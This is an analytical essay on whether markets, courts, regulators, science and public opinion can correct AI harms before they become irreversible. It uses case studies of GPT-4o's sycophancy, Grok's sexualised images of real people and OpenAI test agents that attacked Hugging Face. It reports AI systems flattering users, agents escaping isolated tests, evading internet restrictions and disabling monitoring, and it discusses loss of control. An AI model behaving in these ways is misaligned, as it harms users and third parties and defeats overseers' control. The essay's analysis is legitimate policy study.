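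Knight Capital bore its own trading losses, and its shares lost about three-quarters of their value in two days. But many of the people whom AI harms are not customers of the company that made it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which didn't have to be an OpenAI customer to be attacked. A girl whose classmate makes fake nudes of her with AI has no subscription to cancel. Victims who aren't customers can go to court or to the newspapers, but they can't put pressure on the company by refusing to buy from it.

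Some developers also have no public share price. OpenAI and Anthropic grew mostly as private companies, whose value becomes known mainly when they raise money. Investors can still refuse to fund them after an incident, but outsiders can't follow investors' opinion from minute to minute, as they could with Thiokol. Google is a listed company, but it earns so much from advertising that a harm from one of its AI models might hardly affect its share price.

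When investors react to AI, they may push a developer in the wrong direction. In February 2023 Google published an advert in which its chatbot Bard made a mistake about a space telescope. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 8% in a day, a loss of roughly $100 billion. The mistake harmed nobody. Investors seem to have worried mostly that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and the natural response was to release better models sooner.

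Competition creates the same pressure between developers that know about a danger. Suppose two of them find the same fault in their models, and fixing it takes six months. If both wait for the fix, neither loses customers to the other, but a company that waits alone loses $2 billion of sales to its rival. Investors then lower their valuation of the careful company and raise their valuation of its rival. So neither company wants to wait alone, even though each would prefer that both wait.

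Large investment funds have some reason to want caution, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. If an AI model damages a hundred businesses, the funds lose money on all of them. But this gives them no financial reason to care about people whose suffering doesn't affect any company's profits. They also have little say in a private developer whose shares they don't own.

### Do investors price in catastrophe?

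Investors can be slow to notice a catastrophe, even one that most of them will survive. China reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an emergency a month later. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, still reached a record high on 19 February 2020, by which time China had reported more than 70,000 cases of COVID. The index then fell by about a third in less than five weeks.

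For AI, interest rates may be more informative than share prices. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and even less if they expect to be dead, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

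A simplified version of the standard formula shows how large the effect could be:

r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The factor γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, m is zero, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the rate is 3%. Raising g to 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define the good outcome, would make it 31%. Raising m to 5% instead would make it 8%.

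Share prices are harder to interpret. Growth would increase companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices. Chow and colleagues say the net effect could go either way.

When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument online, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either such an AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth.

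The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, for example, someone who expects to be rich may still save to buy them. Chow and colleagues did find that countries with higher real rates tended to grow faster afterwards, but they acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and the data come from economies that grew at ordinary speeds.

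*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it to the end. On average, long-term yields fell around the releases, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts a rise. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

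To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. The average fall over all 30 dates was statistically significant for the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not for 30 days. They found no lasting pattern in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall means that each release made investors expect yearly consumption growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction to be 0.098 percentage points lower. Faster progress in AI seems unlikely to have reassured people about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also have evidence that a change in this risk can't fully explain the fall. If everybody dies, ordinary and inflation-protected bonds both become worthless, so a change in the risk should move their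 prices by the same proportion, but the ratio between the two prices changed.

There are more plausible explanations for the falling yields. AI might make shareholders richer while workers, fearing for their wages, save more in safe bonds. Rich people also save a larger share of what they gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean lower expectations of growth, and suggest that growth from AI would make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US government default, but they say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

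The type of model may matter too. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's work. According to their summary, Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of models whose weights stayed private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. So investors seem to react to news about AI, but nobody can yet tell from their reactions whether they expect a catastrophe.

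A more basic objection is that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Andrews and Farboodi account for this in their theory by treating any payment after extinction as worthless. An investor who foresees extinction can still gain beforehand, either by borrowing money to spend and never repay or by betting that interest rates will rise. But banks limit how much she can borrow, and her bet on interest rates pays off only if other investors come to agree with her while she can still spend the winnings, which they won't if the catastrophe comes without warning.

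Interest rates might hardly change even if investors took the danger seriously. Suppose everybody believes there is a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, spread evenly. The yearly risk is then about 0.35%, which by the formula raises the interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can easily hide a change of that size. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect growth of 30% a year soon, but poor evidence that they consider extinction very unlikely.

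Higher interest rates would also be a poor way to restrain a dangerous developer. Everyone who borrows would pay more, including hospitals and families buying houses, and no company would have to change its model. So far, yields have fallen around major AI releases, which if anything makes it slightly cheaper to borrow for the next data centre.

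## What did each mechanism do in three recent AI cases?

Three recent AI cases are dated precisely enough to show who acted first. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users and, according to several lawsuits, contributed to suicides. xAI's chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised images, many of real people. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In each case people noticed something wrong within days, but most of the courts and regulators involved were still working on it months later.

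### GPT-4o, April 2025 to February 2026

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with almost anything, and users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Within two days Sam Altman admitted that the model had become too sycophantic, and by 29 April OpenAI had restored the previous version for free users.

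This correction took about four days because OpenAI responded to customers' complaints by restoring an earlier version, without waiting to establish the cause. It explained the cause afterwards, on 2 May. The update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and its trial with a small group of users had gone well.

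The older version may have been dangerous too. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents are right, the April correction left a deadly fault in place.

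The lawsuit may have changed the product long before any trial. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and 34 days later it introduced parental controls. Raine's father had testified to a Senate committee in the meantime, so it is hard to separate the pressure of the lawsuit from that of the publicity.

Other users, however, wanted to keep GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the next day Altman promised to give it back to paying subscribers. OpenAI didn't remove the model again until 13 February 2026, so the protest kept it in use for about six more months. A later lawsuit over the death of a Colorado man in autumn 2025 alleges that he had returned to GPT-4o after OpenAI restored it.

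OpenAI explained the final removal by saying that newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could have been several hundred thousand people. The lawsuits may also have influenced the decision, but OpenAI didn't say so.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides, and in October 2026 families filed further suits over deaths. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI by mid-November 2026. The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. AFP's *California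 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by the user who later carried out a mass school shooting there. None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

The hard part for these plaintiffs is showing that ChatGPT caused the harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week if 800 million use ChatGPT. Many of them would have been suicidal without a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have helped some. Researchers would need OpenAI's conversation records to find out how often it made things worse. A court can get one person's records through discovery, which may settle that person's case but can't show how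 common the harm is.

### Grok, December 2025 to December 2026

Grok has its own account on X, Elon Musk's social network. From late December 2025, users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posted the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Between then and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

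Because the images were public, outsiders could count them almost at once. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that by 7 January Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. Conger and colleagues later used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

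The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in about eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok made in that time. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, so chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. CCDH also counted swimwear as sexualised and couldn't check consent, so 3 million is not a count of victims. Even so, the most cautious of these estimates means about 200,000 sexualised images a day.

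| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India | Sent X a notice demanding that it deal with the images |
| 6 | Investors | Put $20 billion into xAI |
| 8 or 9 | X | Limited image-making by Grok's account to paying users |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Opened an inquiry into X |
| 14 | California | Opened an investigation |
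| 14 | X | Barred Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes |
| 16 | California | Demanded that xAI stop, and confirm its steps within five days |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened an inquiry into X |

Conger and colleagues date the paid-only limit to 8 January and say it greatly reduced the number of images. If X had imposed it six days earlier, when India complained, it could have prevented about 1.2 million sexualised images, based on the average rate. X did remove 3,500 posts and 600 accounts after the complaint, according to a government source cited in The Star's *How AI 'deepfakes' became Elon Musk's latest scandal* (2026). The removed posts amounted to less than a thousandth of what Grok had posted.

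X never said which pressure led it to act. By 14 January, no court had ordered anything and no regulator had finished an investigation, but the company had faced threats. The Star reports that Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue, and that the British prime minister promised to control Grok if X couldn't. X announced the wider restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its inquiry and on the same day as California's announcement. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) dates the formal demand two days later, so the demand can't have caused the restrictions.

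#### Did the restrictions work?

Grok's safeguards worked in public but much less well in private. Nine journalists gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't agreed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters investigation, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. With so few requests, chance could explain the fall from 82% to 67%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every comparable request, so effective safeguards were clearly possible. The journalists didn't ask for full nudity, so their tests don't show how Grok would have responded to that.

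Ofcom said in October 2026 that it couldn't investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. But Ofcom says that xAI blocked people from making revealing images of real people in the app in January, after talks with the regulator. The Reuters tests included journalists in the UK and found Grok still complying with such requests at the end of that month, so the block either came later or didn't always work. The talks later persuaded xAI to stop UK users from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image generator. Ofcom therefore got the product changed without formal power over it, but only as far as xAI agreed.

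Investors did little to restrain xAI. The company raised $20 billion, above its $15 billion target, according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round* (2026). The investors had presumably agreed most of the terms before the scandal, so the round shows that a week of bad headlines didn't stop the deal, but not that investors were unconcerned. On 2 February SpaceX bought xAI in a share exchange that reportedly valued it at $250 billion, up from $230 billion in January, according to Sacra, a research site for investors. Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of what outsiders thought. X may even have gained customers from the episode. On 6 January its head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

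#### The Dutch injunction

A Dutch court issued a binding order before any regulator did. Offlimits, a Dutch centre that deals with online sexual abuse, sent X and xAI a formal notice on 4 February. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits then sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. The Amsterdam court heard the case on 12 March and ruled on 26 March, 50 days after the notice and 85 days after the surge began.

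The companies told Offlimits in writing on 9 March that Grok could no longer make such images. On the same day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph and got a sexualised video of a real person. The judges found that this cast reasonable doubt on the safeguards. They also noted that xAI argued both that Grok could no longer make child abuse images and that nobody could guarantee this. Because xAI controls what Grok can do, they rejected its argument that only the users who typed the requests were responsible.

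The court ordered that Grok stop making child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also ordered X to stop offering Grok while the violations continue. The penalty is €100,000 a day for each defendant, but the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, reports that it is capped at €10 million. The cap is roughly 2% of xAI's annual revenue, which Sacra puts at about $500 million at the end of 2025, excluding X's advertising, so a company determined to ignore the order could afford to. Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the people in the photographs live.

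#### Regulators and American courts

Nine months into its inquiry, when Ofcom published its October update, it still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. If it provisionally finds that X did, X can respond before the final decision. But under Liu's test, described at the start, Ofcom had already "responded" on 12 January by opening a formal review.

The European Commission's inquiry was also still open on 3 December, 311 days after it began. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that Europe already had the rules it needed. The Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before they add a feature likely to affect those risks critically. X filed three annual reports without mentioning Grok, and one of them called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If Vergnolle is right that Grok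 belonged in these reports, the law required X to assess its risks in advance, but enforcement still depended on somebody checking afterwards.

The Commission has reasons to be slow. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, says that officials want decisions that will survive in court, and care more about improving services than collecting fines. By early December they had made 20 preliminary findings against platforms and fined three companies. One was X, which was fined €120 million over its blue checkmarks after a two-year investigation. X is now seeking to annul the fine with the support of the US Justice Department, according to ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026). A regulator that expects the US government to side with a company has good reason to prepare carefully, but that caution doesn't help the people in the pictures.

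The EU has passed a ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect in early December. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that removing content once the harm is done is "not nearly enough". The ban came about eleven months after the surge, a shorter delay than for the Take It Down Act in the United States.

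American courts are further behind. Ten months after the images appeared, judges were still dealing with where people may sue. On 28 September a federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women depicted in Grok's images (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexual images of her, and xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. In October a judge let xAI's suit continue (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*).

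### OpenAI's agents, July to November 2026

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents, which were supposed to be in an isolated test, had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced the finding the next day.

OpenAI moved to contain the agents when it discovered this. On 18 August it said it had since stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI lost research time to these pauses, and no court had ordered them. But the pauses didn't solve the problem, and on 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause of training, testing and tool use for its most capable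 models, and shelved the release planned for October.

On 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on what the agents had done. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The researchers' work was extremely fast by the standards of science because they were reconstructing a single event from records and didn't have to wait for a disease to develop or for another team to replicate the result.

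#### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 126 days after the attack ended. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers a whole community. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had described the attack as a "warning shot". Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI developer has found.

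Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and a company that looked less carefully might have reported fewer. But the complaint alleges that some incidents reached outside systems, including Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI had an earlier warning. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

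The fines could be small or large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count many more violations when a company misleads the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for sending out misleading material about a medical implant hundreds of thousands of times. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

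An injunction would matter more than the fines. It would make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it is already doing both, but the order would prevent it from quietly dropping these measures once a competitor caught up. Florida's emergency motion in September had asked for far more, including independent approval of new models.

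#### The money afterwards

OpenAI's business seems to have kept growing. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) cited unnamed sources for that figure, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. Reports in mid-August had put the figure at more than $40 billion, and a jump that large in under seven weeks may partly reflect different ways of counting. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI set that target after announcing its broad pause and had not completed a sale at that valuation.

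The reported figures don't fit the idea that a leading developer quickly loses customers after a serious safety failure. Customers and investors may have thought that OpenAI handled the attack well, or they may not have cared. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

California also has a financial interest. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, by an August count, with half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, but a state that relies on two companies for its surplus has a reason to prefer an order about testing to one that would stop the defendant from building models. Wilf-Townsend expects judges to have a similar preference.

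### The cases side by side

The table has two columns for GPT-4o, one for the flattering update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, and one for the separate harm alleged in the lawsuits.

| | GPT-4o's flattery | Deaths allegedly linked to GPT-4o | Grok's images | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 25 April 2025 | By April 2025, as alleged | Late December 2025 | 11 July 2026 |
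| Detection | Within two days, by users | After the deaths, by families | By 2 January, by users and India | By 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| First effective change | 28 to 29 April 2025, older version restored | Unclear; parental controls in September 2025, removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 | 8 January 2026, paid-only limit | 20 July 2026, agents contained, but not for good |
| Courts by then | Nothing | At least eight lawsuits, no verdict | Nothing | Nothing |
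| Science by then | Nothing published | No agreement on cause | First counts of the images | Nothing published |
| Public by then | Users' complaints | Parents wanted safeguards, users wanted the model back | Global outcry and government complaints | Little time to react |
| Markets by then | No visible reaction | Few users still chose the model | $20 billion for xAI | No visible reaction |

The entry for courts in the second column refers to the removal in February 2026. If the parental controls count as the first effective change, only the Raines' lawsuit and a few others against chatbot makers came before it. Nobody has shown that the controls prevented any deaths, and they couldn't have helped the adults.

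The dates of the first changes make the developers look somewhat faster at correcting harm than they were. X's limit reduced the flow of images but didn't stop it, and another of OpenAI's agents got past its restrictions two months after the company had contained the first group. Of the four corrections, only the withdrawal of the flattering update clearly stopped the harm.

### Who waited for whom?

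Everybody else acted only after someone noticed the harm, which depended on whether it was public. Grok posted its pictures where anyone could count them. Users shared screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery because they found it funny. The Raines learned what their son had been discussing with ChatGPT only when they looked at his phone after he died. X's first restrictions likewise covered Grok's public account, which had caused the outcry, but not the private app.

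In the Grok case, governments waited for the public to react, and regulators waited for evidence. Offlimits gave up waiting for the regulators and went to court. The Dutch judges could act quickly because Offlimits had run its own test of Grok, at almost no cost, only days before the hearing. They didn't need an epidemiologist to explain the harm of digitally undressing someone, or an expert to establish that Grok had done it. The Raines can show what ChatGPT wrote to their son, but they have no similar test to show what would have happened if it had written something else.

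In the Hugging Face case, nearly everyone had to wait for information from OpenAI. Hugging Face could report that it had been attacked, but it was OpenAI that identified the attackers as its own agents. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's records. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, after these reports had appeared, and sued the following month. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also relies on OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

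This dependence could make companies more secretive. OpenAI published a lot about its failures, and California is using some of it against the company. Another developer might conclude that it should investigate less and publish nothing. Bonta would presumably reply that OpenAI hasn't been open enough, since he says its lack of transparency hides the true extent of the violations. A state can also demand documents, as his office did, but it has to know there is something to ask about. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, or OpenAI had kept its finding to itself, there might have been no subpoena.

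Investors didn't wait for anyone else to act, but they had little to react to, because the companies had lost little money from departing customers or court awards. The one binding order against xAI has a cap of €10 million, about 0.005% of the company's $230 billion value, so an investor could reasonably ignore it.

Developers made almost all the changes. X restricted Grok, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering update and eventually GPT-4o. OpenAI also contained its agents and paused its training, though the attack had ended before OpenAI discovered its own part in it. Outsiders supplied pressure and sometimes evidence, but each company chose when to act and how far to go. X could therefore begin by charging for image-making instead of stopping it, and OpenAI could bring back a model it had just retired.

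The governments that blocked Grok were the only outsiders who stopped a harm without the developer's help, except perhaps Hugging Face's own security staff. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within two weeks of the surge, before Ofcom opened its inquiry, and the Philippines followed in mid-January. Each block also cut off harmless uses of Grok in that country, and did not stop people elsewhere from misusing photographs of women from there. All three governments lifted their blocks within weeks, after promises of better safeguards.

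## Which of them could act before AI damage becomes irreversible?

The national blocks on Grok came too late for the women already shown in its images, but they could still protect others. Some AI harms leave much less time for correction, and a few leave none.

### Hours, weeks, years or all at once

An attack by AI agents can do permanent damage within hours. A judge can issue a restraining order that quickly, but only against somebody the plaintiff can name. OpenAI didn't identify the agents that attacked Hugging Face as its own until a week after the attack ended, so during the attack nobody could have told a court whom to restrain. Voters and investors didn't know about it either. Outsiders can help against such fast harms only if they prepare. Researchers can build monitors that cut off an agent when it behaves suspiciously, and insurers can refuse to cover a developer that doesn't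 use them.

An engineered epidemic might leave only weeks to act, and COVID is the best guide to what science can do in that time. Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and a volunteer received the first dose of an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later. That speed was possible because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and developing the vaccine technology. But mass vaccination began only in December, after more than a million people had died. Public fear had an effect sooner, helping push many governments to close schools and businesses by the end of March, a period in which lawsuits could have done very little.

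A correction within weeks still prevents further victims of fake nudes. In the Grok case, public outcry and the Dutch court were both quick enough, the court partly because Offlimits had presented its own test.

Dependence on AI builds up over years, which gives slow institutions a chance to act. The states' case against Meta took three years and still came in time for children who hadn't joined its apps yet. But institutions may have less time with AI than they had with social media. Anthropic came to rely on Claude for most of its new code in about 15 months, less than half the length of a federal lawsuit.

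Once a developer has released a dangerous model's weights, no one can recall them. An AI system that escaped human control and could prevent people from shutting it down might also be impossible to correct, though experts disagree about whether this could happen. In both cases, people have to prevent the release or escape.

| Harm | Time to irreversibility | Could act without preparation | Could act if prepared | Too slow |
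|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by AI agents | Hours to days | None | Science, insurers | Courts, public opinion |
| Engineered epidemic | Weeks | Public opinion | Science | Courts, markets |
| Fake nudes of real people | At once for each victim, weeks for the next ones | Public opinion | Courts | Markets |
| Dependence on AI | Years | All four, if they notice the harm | | |
| Release of dangerous weights | At once | None | None | All four, unless they prevent the release |
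| Loss of control over an AI system | Possibly at once | None | None | All four, unless they prevent it |

These judgments rest on a small number of cases and concern only whether a mechanism could act in time. It may still not act, as when investors had time to punish xAI but gave it $20 billion.

### The argument that correction must sometimes fail

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the classic argument against relying on correction. He defines an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom calls the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage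 and learn from it, "unworkable" for such risks because nobody would get a second try.

He adds that people's instincts and institutions for dealing with danger come from long experience of epidemics, wars and car accidents, which happened many times and always left survivors who could learn from them. Markets are also likely to provide too little protection, because preventing an extinction saves everybody, including people who paid nothing towards it.

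In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the law professor Cass Sunstein makes a more moderate case that also covers smaller losses. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, he thinks they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. He compares this to buying an option, as an investor might pay now for the right to buy a share next year. If the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, he thinks regulators should take special precautions against it.

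These rules rest on different reasons for caring about irreversibility. Sunstein (2010) distinguishes two in *Irreversibility*. The first is that people may learn something and change their minds, which makes flexibility valuable. The second is that some things are irreplaceable, so losing them is worse than their price suggests. If nobody will learn anything by waiting, the first reason no longer applies, but an irreplaceable loss is just as bad.

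Applied to AI, the full argument needs five premises:

1. AI could do damage that leaves nothing for a later correction to save.
2. The damage could become irreversible before anyone could detect it, find its cause and stop it.
3. No smaller accident would lead people to prevent it first.
4. The chance of this is large enough to matter.
5. People can reduce that chance beforehand, at a cost that is worth paying.

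If AI damage is irreversible, happens quickly and comes without a useful warning, correcting it afterwards must fail. That justifies acting beforehand only if the danger is also likely enough and the burden of prevention is small enough.

The first atomic bomb test shows that prevention can sometimes take little effort. Physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this, so they did the calculations beforehand and concluded that it couldn't happen. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, since people have to act on what they know. Nobody has an equally reliable theory for predicting what a very capable AI system will do.

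### The case for trial and error

An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) argues that the damage could not be total, because people aren't powerful enough to build something that would kill everyone and can recover from the ordinary mistakes of science. It also compares worrying about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else.

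The comparison is fair to anyone who multiplies an invented probability by an enormous loss, but less fair to the experts in the Saeri survey. They put the chance of several AI catastrophes above 10%, although their definition of catastrophe was far broader than extinction. Humanity's record of recovery isn't very reassuring either, because people can only look back on mistakes that humanity survived.

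The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky mainly attacked the premise about prevention. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies can't foresee most of their dangers, and that trying to prevent every imaginable one uses up money and knowledge they will need for the others. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm, which he thought people develop by trying things, finding mistakes while they are small, and getting richer. He also argued that if a technology can't be used until someone proves it safe, people die whom it would have saved. He accepted prevention for well-understood dangers.

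Two earthquakes in early 2010 illustrate his argument and its limits. One killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti, while a far stronger one killed about 500 in Chile, a much richer country. But Chile also had strict building rules, which it had tightened after previous earthquakes, so resilience can depend on rules made in advance. Chileans could learn from the earlier earthquakes only because most of them had survived.

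The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly deny that the damage would come too fast. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) raises the possibility, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, that AI will have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, at a rate that societies can adapt to. A better model changes little until companies build products with it and other organisations reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them. Adoption tends to be even slower in fields like medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

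Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of AI causing human extinction well enough to base policy on it. They recommend measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better computer security. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody.

Slow adoption gives people time to correct harms that arise through adoption, such as job losses. It gives much less protection against harms like the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting them. A developer can also use a new model for its own research before the public has heard of it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Hugging Face noticed the attack and that nobody reported lasting damage. That supports their confidence in ordinary defences, at least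 against the agents of July 2026.

Other critics think that early rules have more drawbacks than their supporters admit. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky", because businesses adapt to them and people who profit from compliance then defend them. Their example is a California fire-safety rule for furniture, which effectively became a national standard and led manufacturers to fill sofas with potentially toxic flame retardants. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson adds that agencies can get so caught up in their own procedures that they stop updating their rules.

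Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts, which decide one dispute at a time. They say slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is making a mistake permanent. That is reasonable for defamation by a chatbot, which a court can remedy fairly well after three years. But they accept narrow, temporary statutes for truly new risks to whole systems.

California took nearly forty years to change its furniture rule, which it finally did in 2013. Bad statutes can therefore last for decades, but they can be reversed, unlike extinction. Bad rules can still do irreversible harm. Delaying a medicine, for instance, can kill people, and anyone arguing for precaution has to count those deaths.

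### What is waiting worth?

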